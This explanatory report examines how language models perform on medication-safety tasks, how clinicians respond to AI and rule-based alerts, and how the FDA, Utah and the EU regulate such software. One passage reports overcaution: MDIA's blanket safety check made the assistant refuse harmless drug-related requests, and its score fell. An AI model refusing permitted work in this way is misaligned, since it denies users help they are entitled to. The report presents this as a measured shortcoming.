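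A study without this weakness offers some support for the high sensitivity. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on 213 prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital. Two senior pharmacists wrote the answer key independently and without seeing the model's output, and a third settled their disagreements. The model flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions and cleared 136 of the 151 appropriate ones (90.1%).

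That task was much easier than reviewing an NHS record. The median prescription had two drugs, and the model received the relevant parts of the official package inserts. In 51 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions, the drug did not suit the recorded diagnosis. The sample contained no clinically significant drug interaction and no confirmed contraindication, so the perfect score is no evidence that the model can catch the dangers that most drug-safety benchmarks test for. Liu and colleagues drew the prescriptions at random, and a sample of that size may not include any.

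### The prompt's share of the blame

Some of the failures in the NHS study may come from its prompt. The researchers did not want the model just to tell doctors to seek advice, so they instructed it to give specific actions that would remove the danger. A referral to a specialist did not count as an intervention unless the model also stated what needed to happen. In the methotrexate case, the clinician thought the right first step was to talk to the specialist, which is close to the kind of answer the researchers had discouraged.

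The prompt also gave "Stop verapamil immediately" as an example of a good intervention for a patient on a beta-blocker. The model gave the same advice in the one failure rated as potentially severe, which involved a 76-year-old woman with heart failure. Verapamil is dangerous in heart failure, but she was probably taking it to control her heart rate. The clinician wanted to confirm this and consider a safer replacement before stopping it. The model may have copied the example, though it might have given the same advice without it.

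The model also had to answer in one go and could not ask for missing facts. A system that could ask questions might avoid many of the 51 failures in which the model acted despite uncertainty. Normand and colleagues had less than a month between fixing the system and losing access to the data, and could not test other prompts thoroughly.

The prompt does not explain all of the errors, however, because models do not always act on the facts and instructions they are given. The prompt told the model that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose that no single tablet provides, but the model still treated the two strengths of ramipril as a mistake. It also told the model to consider whether a patient was receiving end-of-life care. Models tested on MedPIC-Bench tended to mention a changed fact without acting on it. Hou and colleagues found that 69.8% of the models' wrong answers kept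 the same choice of drug after a safety rule had stopped applying.

### Other models and later work

Stronger models than gpt-oss-120b existed at the time, and newer ones have since overtaken it by a wide margin. The researchers compared six set-ups, all using models that could run on the secure system. On the automated scale from 0 to 1, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.459 at its medium reasoning setting and 0.435 when it reasoned for longer, a difference that could be due to chance. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 0.334. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 0.196, and its medical version, MedGemma, scored slightly higher, at 0.239.

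This comparison favours gpt-oss-120b because the answer key came from the clinician's comments on that model's reviews, and gpt-oss-120b turned those comments into lists of problems. If another model had found a real problem that neither gpt-oss-120b nor the clinician had noticed, it would have lost points. The gap between the larger and smaller versions is probably real, but a much better model could not have received full credit under this key.

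The researchers also added a line to each record giving the patient's ethnicity as White, Asian or Black. Average scores were almost identical, at 0.472, 0.474 and 0.471.

No one appears to have repeated the NHS study with a newer model. The code is public, but the researchers' access to the records ended in November 2025, so a repeat on the same patients would need new permission. In the most useful version, two clinicians would list each patient's problems before either saw a model's answer.

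The nearest evidence on newer models comes from American hospital records. In *RxEval*, 16 models had to select the drugs, doses and routes that doctors had ordered at a given moment, from a list that also contained five wrong options. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, but it matched the doctors' orders exactly only 46.1% of the time. This figure is not comparable with the 46.9% in the NHS study, because selecting a prescription from a list is a different task from reviewing a patient's medicines. The doctors' orders also may not always have been right. Even so, the newer models sometimes overlooked allergy entries or failed to draw the right conclusion from the facts in a record, so these weaknesses are not confined to gpt-oss-120b.

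*A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) describes a familiar kind of mistake in a system that checks hospital prescriptions. Its language model flagged ordinary saline as unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis, because package inserts do not list dissolving other drugs or flushing a drip line as medical uses. Any hospital pharmacist would know that saline is prescribed for these purposes. But the same system found most of the risks from a patient's frailty or poor kidney function, while a rule-based checker found none.

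In *AI needs patient-level data to be 'clinically useful'*, Paola (2026) reports on a review which concluded that AI for identifying drug interactions was still at an "early stage" of readiness for practice, despite substantial progress in its methods.

Developers have nevertheless begun to cite the NHS result. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, use the contrast between 100% and 46.9% to support their medical assistant's safety check, which compares drugs with a short list of dangerous patient conditions. Such a list can catch well-known contraindications, but these were among the problems that gpt-oss-120b handled best. When the developers applied the check to every task instead of only to documents such as prescriptions and discharge instructions, the assistant's benchmark score fell by 13.8 points in a trial of 50 cases because it refused harmless requests that mentioned a drug.

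## Whether a model's score carries over to the people who use it

Nobody acted on the model's reviews in the NHS study. In a clinic, a person decides what to do with the advice. That person may give the model incomplete information, ignore a correct warning, accept a wrong one or catch a mistake, so the resulting care can be safer or less safe than one would expect from the model's score.

In an invented example, a doctor working alone notices 60% of dangerous prescriptions, a model flags 70%, and their misses are unrelated. The share they catch together depends on how the doctor uses the flags.

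| What the doctor does | Dangerous prescriptions caught |
|---|---|
| Acts on every correct flag | 88% |
| Accepts only half of the flags for dangers the doctor had missed | 74% |
| Does the same, but also relaxes when the model is silent and notices only 20% of the dangers it does not flag | 62% |

The model's score is 70% in all three cases. In the third, the doctor and model together do worse than the model alone and hardly better than the doctor alone.

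Users also control what information the model receives, which helps explain why the chatbots in Raman and colleagues' diagnosis data did much worse when talking with patients than when prompted by doctors.

### How often clinicians override drug alerts

For decades, rule-based interaction checkers have given correct warnings that clinicians did not act on. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of how clinicians respond to interaction alerts. On average, clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts, going ahead with the order despite the warning. The rate in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

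A doctor who overrides an alert may still follow its advice. Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If they did as they said, about 60% of the overrides followed the alert's advice. But a doctor in a hurry may choose a reason just to close the window.

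Doctors also commonly override alerts because the patient has already tolerated the combination, there is no reasonable alternative, or the alert is clinically irrelevant (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*). Researchers disagree widely about how often such overrides are justified. In one intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues reviewed, assessors considered 82% of overrides of drug-interaction alerts appropriate, while in another, assessors considered none appropriate. Differences between doctors are unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the assessors probably applied different standards.

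Removing unimportant alerts helps, but prescribers still override many of the rest, sometimes inappropriately. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where unimportant alerts had already been screened out. Prescribers still overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts. The researchers checked 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 32% of them inappropriate. Some of these put patients at risk of sharp falls in blood pressure or of serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal reaction to certain antidepressants and other drugs. If those overrides were typical, prescribers wrongly dismissed nearly one alert in five, but the true share is probably lower because the sample came from the heaviest overriders.

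Even when alerts change prescriptions, the benefit to patients is uncertain. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight studies, seven of them randomized trials, with 43,413 patients in total. Alerts had a modest effect on prescribing (odds ratio 2.08, confidence interval 1.01 to 4.27). For the harmful interactions that the alerts were meant to prevent, the odds ratio was 0.86 (confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34), so the alerts may have prevented many of these interactions or none. This is a reason to doubt the much larger benefit that the study of Leapfrog scores in five hospitals suggested.

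### Physicians working with GPT-5.4

Language models can explain their warnings and answer questions about them, which might make doctors more willing to act on them. Wu and colleagues tested this with 101 American physicians, who each wrote treatment plans for six cases from NOHARM, the benchmark built from doctors' questions to specialists. The physicians could use the internet and ordinary reference works but no AI for two cases, had a chat window with GPT-5.4 for another two, and could use anything, including commercial AI tools, for the last two. The order varied between physicians, and the program that had graded the models also graded the plans.

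The physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. One reason is that they made little use of the AI. Only 72 of the 101 physicians messaged GPT-5.4, and those who did sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often recommended appropriate actions that the physicians left out of their plans.

Wu and colleagues calculated how the physicians' plans would have scored if the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations. The combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' own plans and GPT-5.4's advice in those conversations. The physicians' plans and GPT-5.4's advice each included useful actions that the other lacked, so a physician who followed only GPT-5.4's advice would also have left out some useful actions.

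The grading probably exaggerates the models' lead over the physicians. It rewards complete plans, and a physician may leave out routine advice or follow-up as obvious. A physician's good idea could also earn no credit if none of the models that supplied the list of actions had suggested it. The comparison between physicians with and without AI is fairer, though a physician who copied the model's long list would benefit from the same scoring. That comparison is good evidence that AI made the plans more complete. It is less clear whether patients would have been better off, because none were involved.

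### Pharmacists working with a model

A model's score can also understate its usefulness. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested pharmacists with and without a language model on 91 scenarios from 16 medical specialties. According to the review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, pharmacists with the model found about 32% more drug-related problems than pharmacists alone, while the model alone did worse than the pharmacists. A hospital that had only compared the model alone with pharmacists would have rejected a system that helped them.

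The size of the benefit may depend on who took part. An earlier version of the study, *Development and Testing of a Novel Large Language Model-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2024), used three junior pharmacists with less than two years' experience. They had an hour for seven or eight scenarios, about eight minutes each. Inexperienced pharmacists working quickly probably have more to gain from a second opinion than a senior pharmacist with more time.

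In this study, pharmacists using the model did better than the model alone, while in NOHARM, physicians using GPT-5.4 did worse than many models alone. This may be because GPT-5.4 is much newer than the GPT-4 system the pharmacists used. As models improve, they leave fewer errors for a person to correct, and ignoring their advice is more likely to be a mistake. The tasks could also explain the difference, since finding errors in a prescription is narrower than writing a complete plan.

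### An AI safety net in Nairobi

The largest test with real patients took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most of the care. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the record as the clinician fills it in. It shows a green mark if it finds no concern and a yellow mark if it has advice the clinician may open. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can then continue without changing anything.

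Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool and about 57% without it.

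The tool had much less effect in its first month. Treatment errors were only 4.3% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Visits by clinicians with the tool ended with an unresolved red alert almost as often as visits by clinicians without it, whose alerts were hidden from them. Penda then made the software faster, coached the clinicians and showed each of them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. GPT-4o's benchmark scores would not have predicted this change, because the model was the same throughout.

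A clinician who took a green mark to mean that the treatment was right would also often have been mistaken, at least by the physicians' standards. The physicians found treatment errors in 33.6% of visits where the tool's last verdict on the treatment was green, compared with 68.1% where it was red.

Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether the treatment contained an error (kappa 0.22). The physicians saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the apparent improvement in care may have been better record-keeping. When GPT-4.1 rated the visits, the reduction in treatment errors was 21.5%, compared with 12.7% when physicians rated them. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4.1 and the model behind AI Consult, funded the study and helped to analyse it.

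### Better notes but no clear gain for patients

In Korom and colleagues' study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said in a follow-up call that they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 38% of patients gave an answer.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of the same tool that examined patients' outcomes more rigorously. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

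Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group. Adjusting for this imbalance is reasonable, but neither the raw nor the adjusted result is clear evidence of a benefit.

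As in the first study, experts who read the notes preferred those written with AI. The odds that they judged a treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with AI. The two results are compatible, since most people who visit a primary care clinic recover even if their treatment is imperfect, and only 2% of these patients had a treatment failure. However, the trial found no clear improvement in prescribing for the conditions it examined closely, including in the correct use of antibiotics for fever. Better ratings for written plans are therefore weak evidence that patients are safer.

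### When the advice is wrong

Agweyu and colleagues also asked experts to review 1,000 pieces of advice from red alerts and how clinicians responded to each piece. The experts considered 918 pieces safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They were neutral about the other 40. The published flow chart includes counts of how clinicians responded to good and bad advice.

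| Experts' view of the advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate, or mostly so (918) | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate, at least somewhat (42) | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Clinicians rejected bad advice more often than good advice, so they were using some judgement. But they followed bad advice in full about as often as good advice. Because there were only 42 bad alerts, the true share that clinicians would follow in full could be from about 12% to 36%. Human review, a safeguard that many rules for medical software depend on, completely stopped fewer than half of the bad alerts.

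Clinicians ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. They completely rejected 206 good alerts and followed 25 bad ones at least in part. The experts also thought that 487 of the 573 decisions to follow advice only partly were unjustified. We can't tell from these counts which problem does more harm, because one dangerous prescription can outweigh many missed improvements. We also can't tell what the clinicians would have done without the alerts, since some may already have been planning the mistake that the tool recommended.

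Over-reliance could become more serious as models improve. Wu and colleagues warn that people are less likely to notice the errors of a system that is usually right, a tendency known as automation bias. Suppose one model gives dangerous advice in 10% of cases and its users catch 80% of those errors, so dangerous advice goes unnoticed in 2% of cases. A second model that gives dangerous advice in 4% of cases would rank far ahead on a benchmark, but if its users caught only half of its errors, dangerous advice would still go unnoticed in 2% of cases.

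Clinicians in Nairobi followed more than three quarters of the tool's alerts in full or in part, whereas prescribers override about four fifths of the alerts from rule-based interaction checkers. The comparison is rough, because the Nairobi tool covered all of primary care and the reviewers counted partial changes. But it suggests that clinicians pay more attention to warnings when most of them are worth reading. That is a reason for benchmarks to penalize false alarms as well as missed dangers.

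### The model tested and the product used

Researchers usually test a model through a programming interface, which lets their software send it questions directly, but doctors and patients use a product built around the model. The product may add hidden instructions, search for sources or shorten the answers, and its maker can change any of this without changing the model's name.

Wu and colleagues typed the 100 basic NOHARM cases into several clinical AI products by hand to check whether the products scored the same as they did through the programming interface. Every product with both results scored lower when tested by hand. The researchers ran the manual tests in April and May 2026 and the automated ones in May and June, so updates may explain part of the gap. One company said it had been in the middle of an update and asked for a second test.

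The wording of a request also affects the quality of the answer. Asking for a complete plan helped the general-purpose models on NOHARM but made the specialised clinical tools' answers worse, probably because the tools' makers had already given them detailed instructions. A score obtained with one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how a product responds to a hospital's own staff.

Timing is another difference between benchmarks and clinical use. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because models that reason for longer would have answered too late to be useful. Even so, when many clinicians began using AI Consult at once, its responses slowed so much that Penda had to rebuild part of the software. Some clinicians also entered prescriptions into the record only after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when a warning could no longer easily change what the patient received, though most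 benchmarks would still give it full marks if it was correct.

OpenEvidence, the search tool for clinicians, came first in two of the comparisons of AI systems on real medical questions and laboratory reports, but pharmacists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found serious errors in its advice on medicines. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW School of Pharmacy, 2026) reports that the tool recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart drug and, when asked about managing a miscarriage, summarised research that did not apply to the question. Jessica Bergsbaken, who led the work, advises clinicians to use such tools alongside other resources.

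These errors are consistent with the rankings, because the best available system can still make dangerous mistakes. A few examples are not enough to estimate how often it makes them. But OpenEvidence says that almost two thirds of American physicians use it, so even a rare dosing error could reach many prescribers. A hospital would need to know the error rate on dosing questions, which an overall ranking does not provide.

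### Reports of patients harmed

Some patients have had adverse drug reactions after using AI. *When generative AI goes off the rails* (Barus, de Canecaude and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem from the perspective of French pharmacovigilance centres, which collect reports of suspected side effects. Its focus on harm to patients matters because benchmarks can measure only the potential for harm.

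Case reports cannot show how common such harm is, because nobody knows how many people asked a chatbot about a medicine and came to no harm. They also cannot easily show that the advice caused the harm. Suppose a man on warfarin takes ibuprofen after a chatbot tells him it is safe, and then has a bleeding ulcer. He might have taken the ibuprofen anyway, as many people do without asking anyone. Unless he kept the conversation, his doctors cannot tell whether the chatbot made a mistake or he never mentioned the warfarin.

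Many cases will never be reported, because a doctor has to think to ask about chatbots and the patient has to be willing to admit using one. Harm from an omission is especially hard to trace, since a patient whose chatbot failed to suggest a blood test may never learn that it should have. Benefits are just as hard to see, because nobody files a report when a chatbot talks someone out of a dangerous drug combination. A rise in reports could therefore mean that chatbots are giving more dangerous advice, that more people are using them, or that doctors are more alert.

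A trial avoids some of these problems because its researchers know how many patients took part and follow all of them in the same way. Agweyu and colleagues recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the AI tool. The researchers acknowledge that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. In the earlier Nairobi study, when staff reported that a patient had been harmed or nearly harmed, Korom and colleagues checked whether the tool had given bad advice, had failed to warn, or had given a warning that could have helped but that the clinician ignored. They found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

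## What regulators require before deployment

Whether a regulator asks for evidence depends mainly on whether the software counts as a medical device. That classification depends on the software's intended use, meaning the task, users and patients for which its maker sells it, and hardly at all on its accuracy. In the United States, for example, a company can sell doctors a drug-interaction checker without showing a regulator any test results.

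### Which drug checkers escape review in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In 2016 Congress removed some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments or body sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
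- It gives recommendations to a health care professional, or supports them.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The agency revised this guidance on January 6 and reissued it with a small correction on January 29. The guidance is not binding, but companies use it to judge whether they need to approach the FDA. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the January 29 version, includes several examples involving medicines.

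| What the software does | The FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Warns a clinician about interactions and allergies, using current drug labels or peer-reviewed sources | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis |
| Warns a clinician that a patient with asthma should not take certain beta-blockers | Not a device, on the same terms |
| Recommends one antibiotic for a clinician to consider | The FDA will not enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
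| Ranks depression treatments without identifying the studies that best match the patient | Device |
| Estimates the risk of digoxin poisoning and indicates when to give the antidote | Device |
| Calculates an insulin dose for a patient to take | Device |

The FDA's examples of software it does not regulate include interaction and contraindication checks, the main subject of drug-safety benchmarks. The exclusion makes sense for rule-based checkers, because a pharmacist can trace each alert to a database entry. Whether a language model qualifies is less clear. The model in the NHS study had no drug reference to consult, so a product built the same way would not match the FDA's example. A product that retrieves the current drug label and shows the relevant passage would come much closer.

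The FDA recommends that developers meet the condition on independent review by stating the software's intended use, listing the information it needs and describing in plain language how they built and validated it. It also recommends that they summarise the results of any clinical studies and show the clinician what is missing from a patient's data. A developer could include a benchmark score in the description. But the FDA sets no minimum score, and because the software is not a device, the agency does not have to check the description before the product goes on sale.

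Users may also be unable to catch a mistake from the reasons that software shows them. On MedPIC-Bench, models often cited the decisive fact about a patient and still answered wrongly. A careful pharmacist might notice the contradiction, but the exemption depends on whether the maker intends the software to allow an independent review. The FDA says only that developers "may need" usability testing in some cases.

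Under device law, a company could therefore offer an exempt checker to every hospital in the country without first testing it on any patient records. Hospitals can still demand evidence, and some do. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centers scrutinise AI tools closely themselves. Small clinics are unlikely to have the staff to do this.

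### Single answers, over-reliance and patients

Under FDA guidance, software that issues a specific treatment directive is a device, but the agency does not intend to enforce the rules for devices if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy is hard to apply to a chatbot. If a doctor asks what to prescribe for a woman on warfarin with a bladder infection, the chatbot might answer only "nitrofurantoin". That may be the only appropriate option for her, but three antibiotics might work equally well for the next patient, and the chatbot might again name only one. Its maker has to decide whether the product needs authorisation before knowing what doctors will ask.

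This leniency is also only a policy. Such software is still legally a device, so the FDA could start enforcing its rules without a new act of Congress.

The guidance on over-reliance concentrates on urgent decisions. The FDA recognises that automation bias can lead to errors of commission and omission. Because a clinician in a hurry has no time to review the basis for a recommendation, the agency treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as a device. For other decisions, it assumes that a clinician with enough information and time will exercise their own judgement. The Nairobi trial gives some reason to doubt this assumption, since clinicians in ordinary primary care followed bad advice in full about as often as good advice.

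The guidance is stricter about software for patients, which remains a device even if it explains its reasoning. An app sold to tell patients whether they can take ibuprofen with warfarin would therefore be a device, although the FDA has separate policies of not enforcing the rules for some low-risk products. General-purpose chatbots answer the same question every day, but MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview. Owens considers them one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. The app and the chatbot could give a patient identical advice and still be regulated differently, because their makers claim different purposes for them.

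### What the FDA has accepted for a device

A company with a new device can often avoid a clinical trial as well, by showing under the 510(k) procedure that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take under a plan set by their clinician. Patients report their blood sugar by voice or text. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the company calls it the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". The language model only handles the conversation, and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

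The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the UpDoc app marks both non-clinical performance and clinical studies as "Not applicable". The agency compared the app with d-Nav, an older insulin product with the same intended use. It accepted studies in which patients and clinicians used the app safely, and documents on the software's design, testing and risks. It also approved a plan for later changes, which must pass every automated test and leave the dosing logic unchanged. The summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model, and it reports no benchmark score.

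UpDoc's clearance is therefore a poor precedent for a model that decides for itself whether two drugs are safe together. The FDA could rely on the older product because UpDoc's dosing works in a similar, predictable way. Even in UpDoc, a mistake in the conversation might matter, because if a patient said "one thirty" and the app recorded 330, a correctly working algorithm would still use the wrong number. The summary gives no error rate for spoken entries, although UpDoc must show that data from any new source it later adds match manual entries exactly.

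Whether UpDoc counts as a generative AI device is also disputed. After UpDoc announced its clearance, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. The department and the company may be using different definitions. Either way, the FDA has not yet authorised a language model to make the judgements that drug-safety benchmarks test.

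Developers also have less official advice than before on what to prove. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) notes that on January 7, 2026, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. That guidance had called for evidence of a sound link between the software's output and the patient's condition, correct processing of the input, and useful results in the intended patients. A benchmark can help to establish correct processing, but it provides little evidence of whether the output is useful in a clinic.

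After the withdrawal, device makers still have a legal duty to show that a device is safe and effective. The withdrawal did leave some confusion, because the version of the decision-support guidance that the FDA issued on January 29 still lists the withdrawn document among the policies the agency intends to follow for patients' software.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the discussion paper as neither draft nor final guidance, and warns companies not to treat it as a statement of the evidence they will need. By the deadline in October, patients, health care providers and companies had sent in hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI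 in medtech?*

Developers usually test software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the FDA as saying that for generative AI the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". The FDA therefore suggests treating a device somewhat like a new doctor, with an exam first, then supervised practice and later reassessment.

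Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten areas that benchmarks could cover. One includes contraindications and interactions. Others include asking follow-up questions, adjusting doses for weight and kidney function, recognising uncertainty, and answering consistently when someone repeats or rewords a question. A developer would choose among them according to the device's purpose and risk. Such a test would be much broader than a drug-pair benchmark, and it could detect a model that never asks a patient about warfarin or that writes a different review on each run.

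In the FDA's view, graders should be independent of both the company seeking approval and the developer of the underlying model, even if the grader is a language model. By that standard, CSEDB's results would need regrading, because DeepSeek-R1 was both tested on the benchmark and used as the grader. The company would also have to test the finished product as it intends to deploy it, so a score for GPT-5.4 through a programming interface would not be enough for an app built on GPT-5.4. The agency also recognises that a public benchmark may have been in a model's training data.

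Good benchmark results would still not be enough on their own. The FDA observes that they "may not fully establish" how a device will perform in real clinical use, and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that they can miss problems with users, workflow and the patient population. The agency suggests five ways to fill the gap:

| Type of evidence | What it would involve for a drug checker |
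|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The model reviews past patients' records |
| Silent trial, which the FDA calls shadow deployment | The model checks live prescriptions, but clinicians do not see its output |
| Standardized patients | Trained actors consult the system |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its advice on real cases |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow what happens when people use it, sometimes in a randomized trial |

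The NHS study combined a retrospective evaluation with clinician adjudication, and the later Nairobi trial was a prospective study. The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. It would ask for more evidence if a device acts more independently or if a wrong answer could do more harm. It would ask for a lot of evidence for a device that advises patients on adjusting insulin, even though the advice is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not reduce that requirement.

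Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not explain which generative AI functions count as devices. Even demanding tests might therefore not apply to many drug checkers. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

### Utah's experiment with prescription renewals

A Utah state office can relax the rules for a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period. In January 2026, without waiting for federal policy, the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system handles prescription renewal requests and, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, also screens for drug interactions. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes the pilot as the first in the nation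 to let an autonomous AI system legally issue routine refills.

Doctronic can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled or addictive substances. These limits remove some obvious dangers, but a renewal can still be unsafe. For example, a man who has taken ibuprofen for years may have started warfarin last month, and a system that relies on him to list his medicines may have no record of it.

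At launch, the company's main public evidence was its claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). That figure is weak evidence of how well the system handles renewals. If 98 of every 100 renewal requests were safe, a program that approved everything would agree with a careful physician 98% of the time while missing every unsafe request. Choosing a treatment is also a different task from deciding whether an old prescription still suits the patient.

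The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report every month how many renewal requests its system approved and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. As long as physicians review every request, the state can use these numbers to work out how many unsafe renewals the system would have approved. This count will be too low if the physicians see the system's decision before making their own, as the clinician did in the NHS study.

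Doctronic must also report complaints and any harm it becomes aware of. The agreement lasts 12 months, either side can end it at any time, and patients keep their right to sue. The agreement includes a disclaimer that the state is neither endorsing nor approving the technology.

Physician review is due to shrink over three phases, and the company must report its benchmark results for each. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. About three months after the system went live, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that the pilot was still in that phase. The results so far therefore come from a system under full supervision and cannot show how safely it would renew prescriptions alone.

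By then nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the office. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its system and the clinicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

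The Utah Medical Licensing Board wants the pilot stopped. In a letter of April 20, 2026, the board objected that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's reply the next day, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

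Other critics point to information the system cannot get. One critic quoted in Drug Topics (2026) notes that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but Doctronic cannot. In May the office considered whether to require the pilot to have access to patients' existing health records. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the advantages of such access with the information clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions. That comparison is fair, since a busy doctor may also renew a drug after glancing at an incomplete record, but it needs data on how often the system and doctors each approve unsafe renewals.

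Utah can waive only its own laws, so the agreement leaves federal law in force. Doctronic's system deals directly with patients, so it seems to fall outside the federal exemption for clinicians' software. However, the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Arizona, Delaware and Texas have similar programmes for relaxing rules, and Hooper Lundy expects that disputes like Utah's could arise there.

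### Europe, Britain and China

European Union law has no general exemption for software that explains its output to clinicians. In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a challenge by the trade association Snitem and Philips France to French certification rules for prescribing software. The court held that a function that uses an individual patient's data to detect contraindications, interactions or excessive doses is a medical device. The case arose under older legislation, but EU guidance on software still draws on the ruling. A reference tool that only displays general information about two drugs would probably not be a device.

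Under the EU Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that informs treatment decisions belongs at least to class IIa, the second-lowest risk class. An independent organisation (a notified body) must assess it before sale. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious or irreversible harm, such as death from a missed drug interaction.

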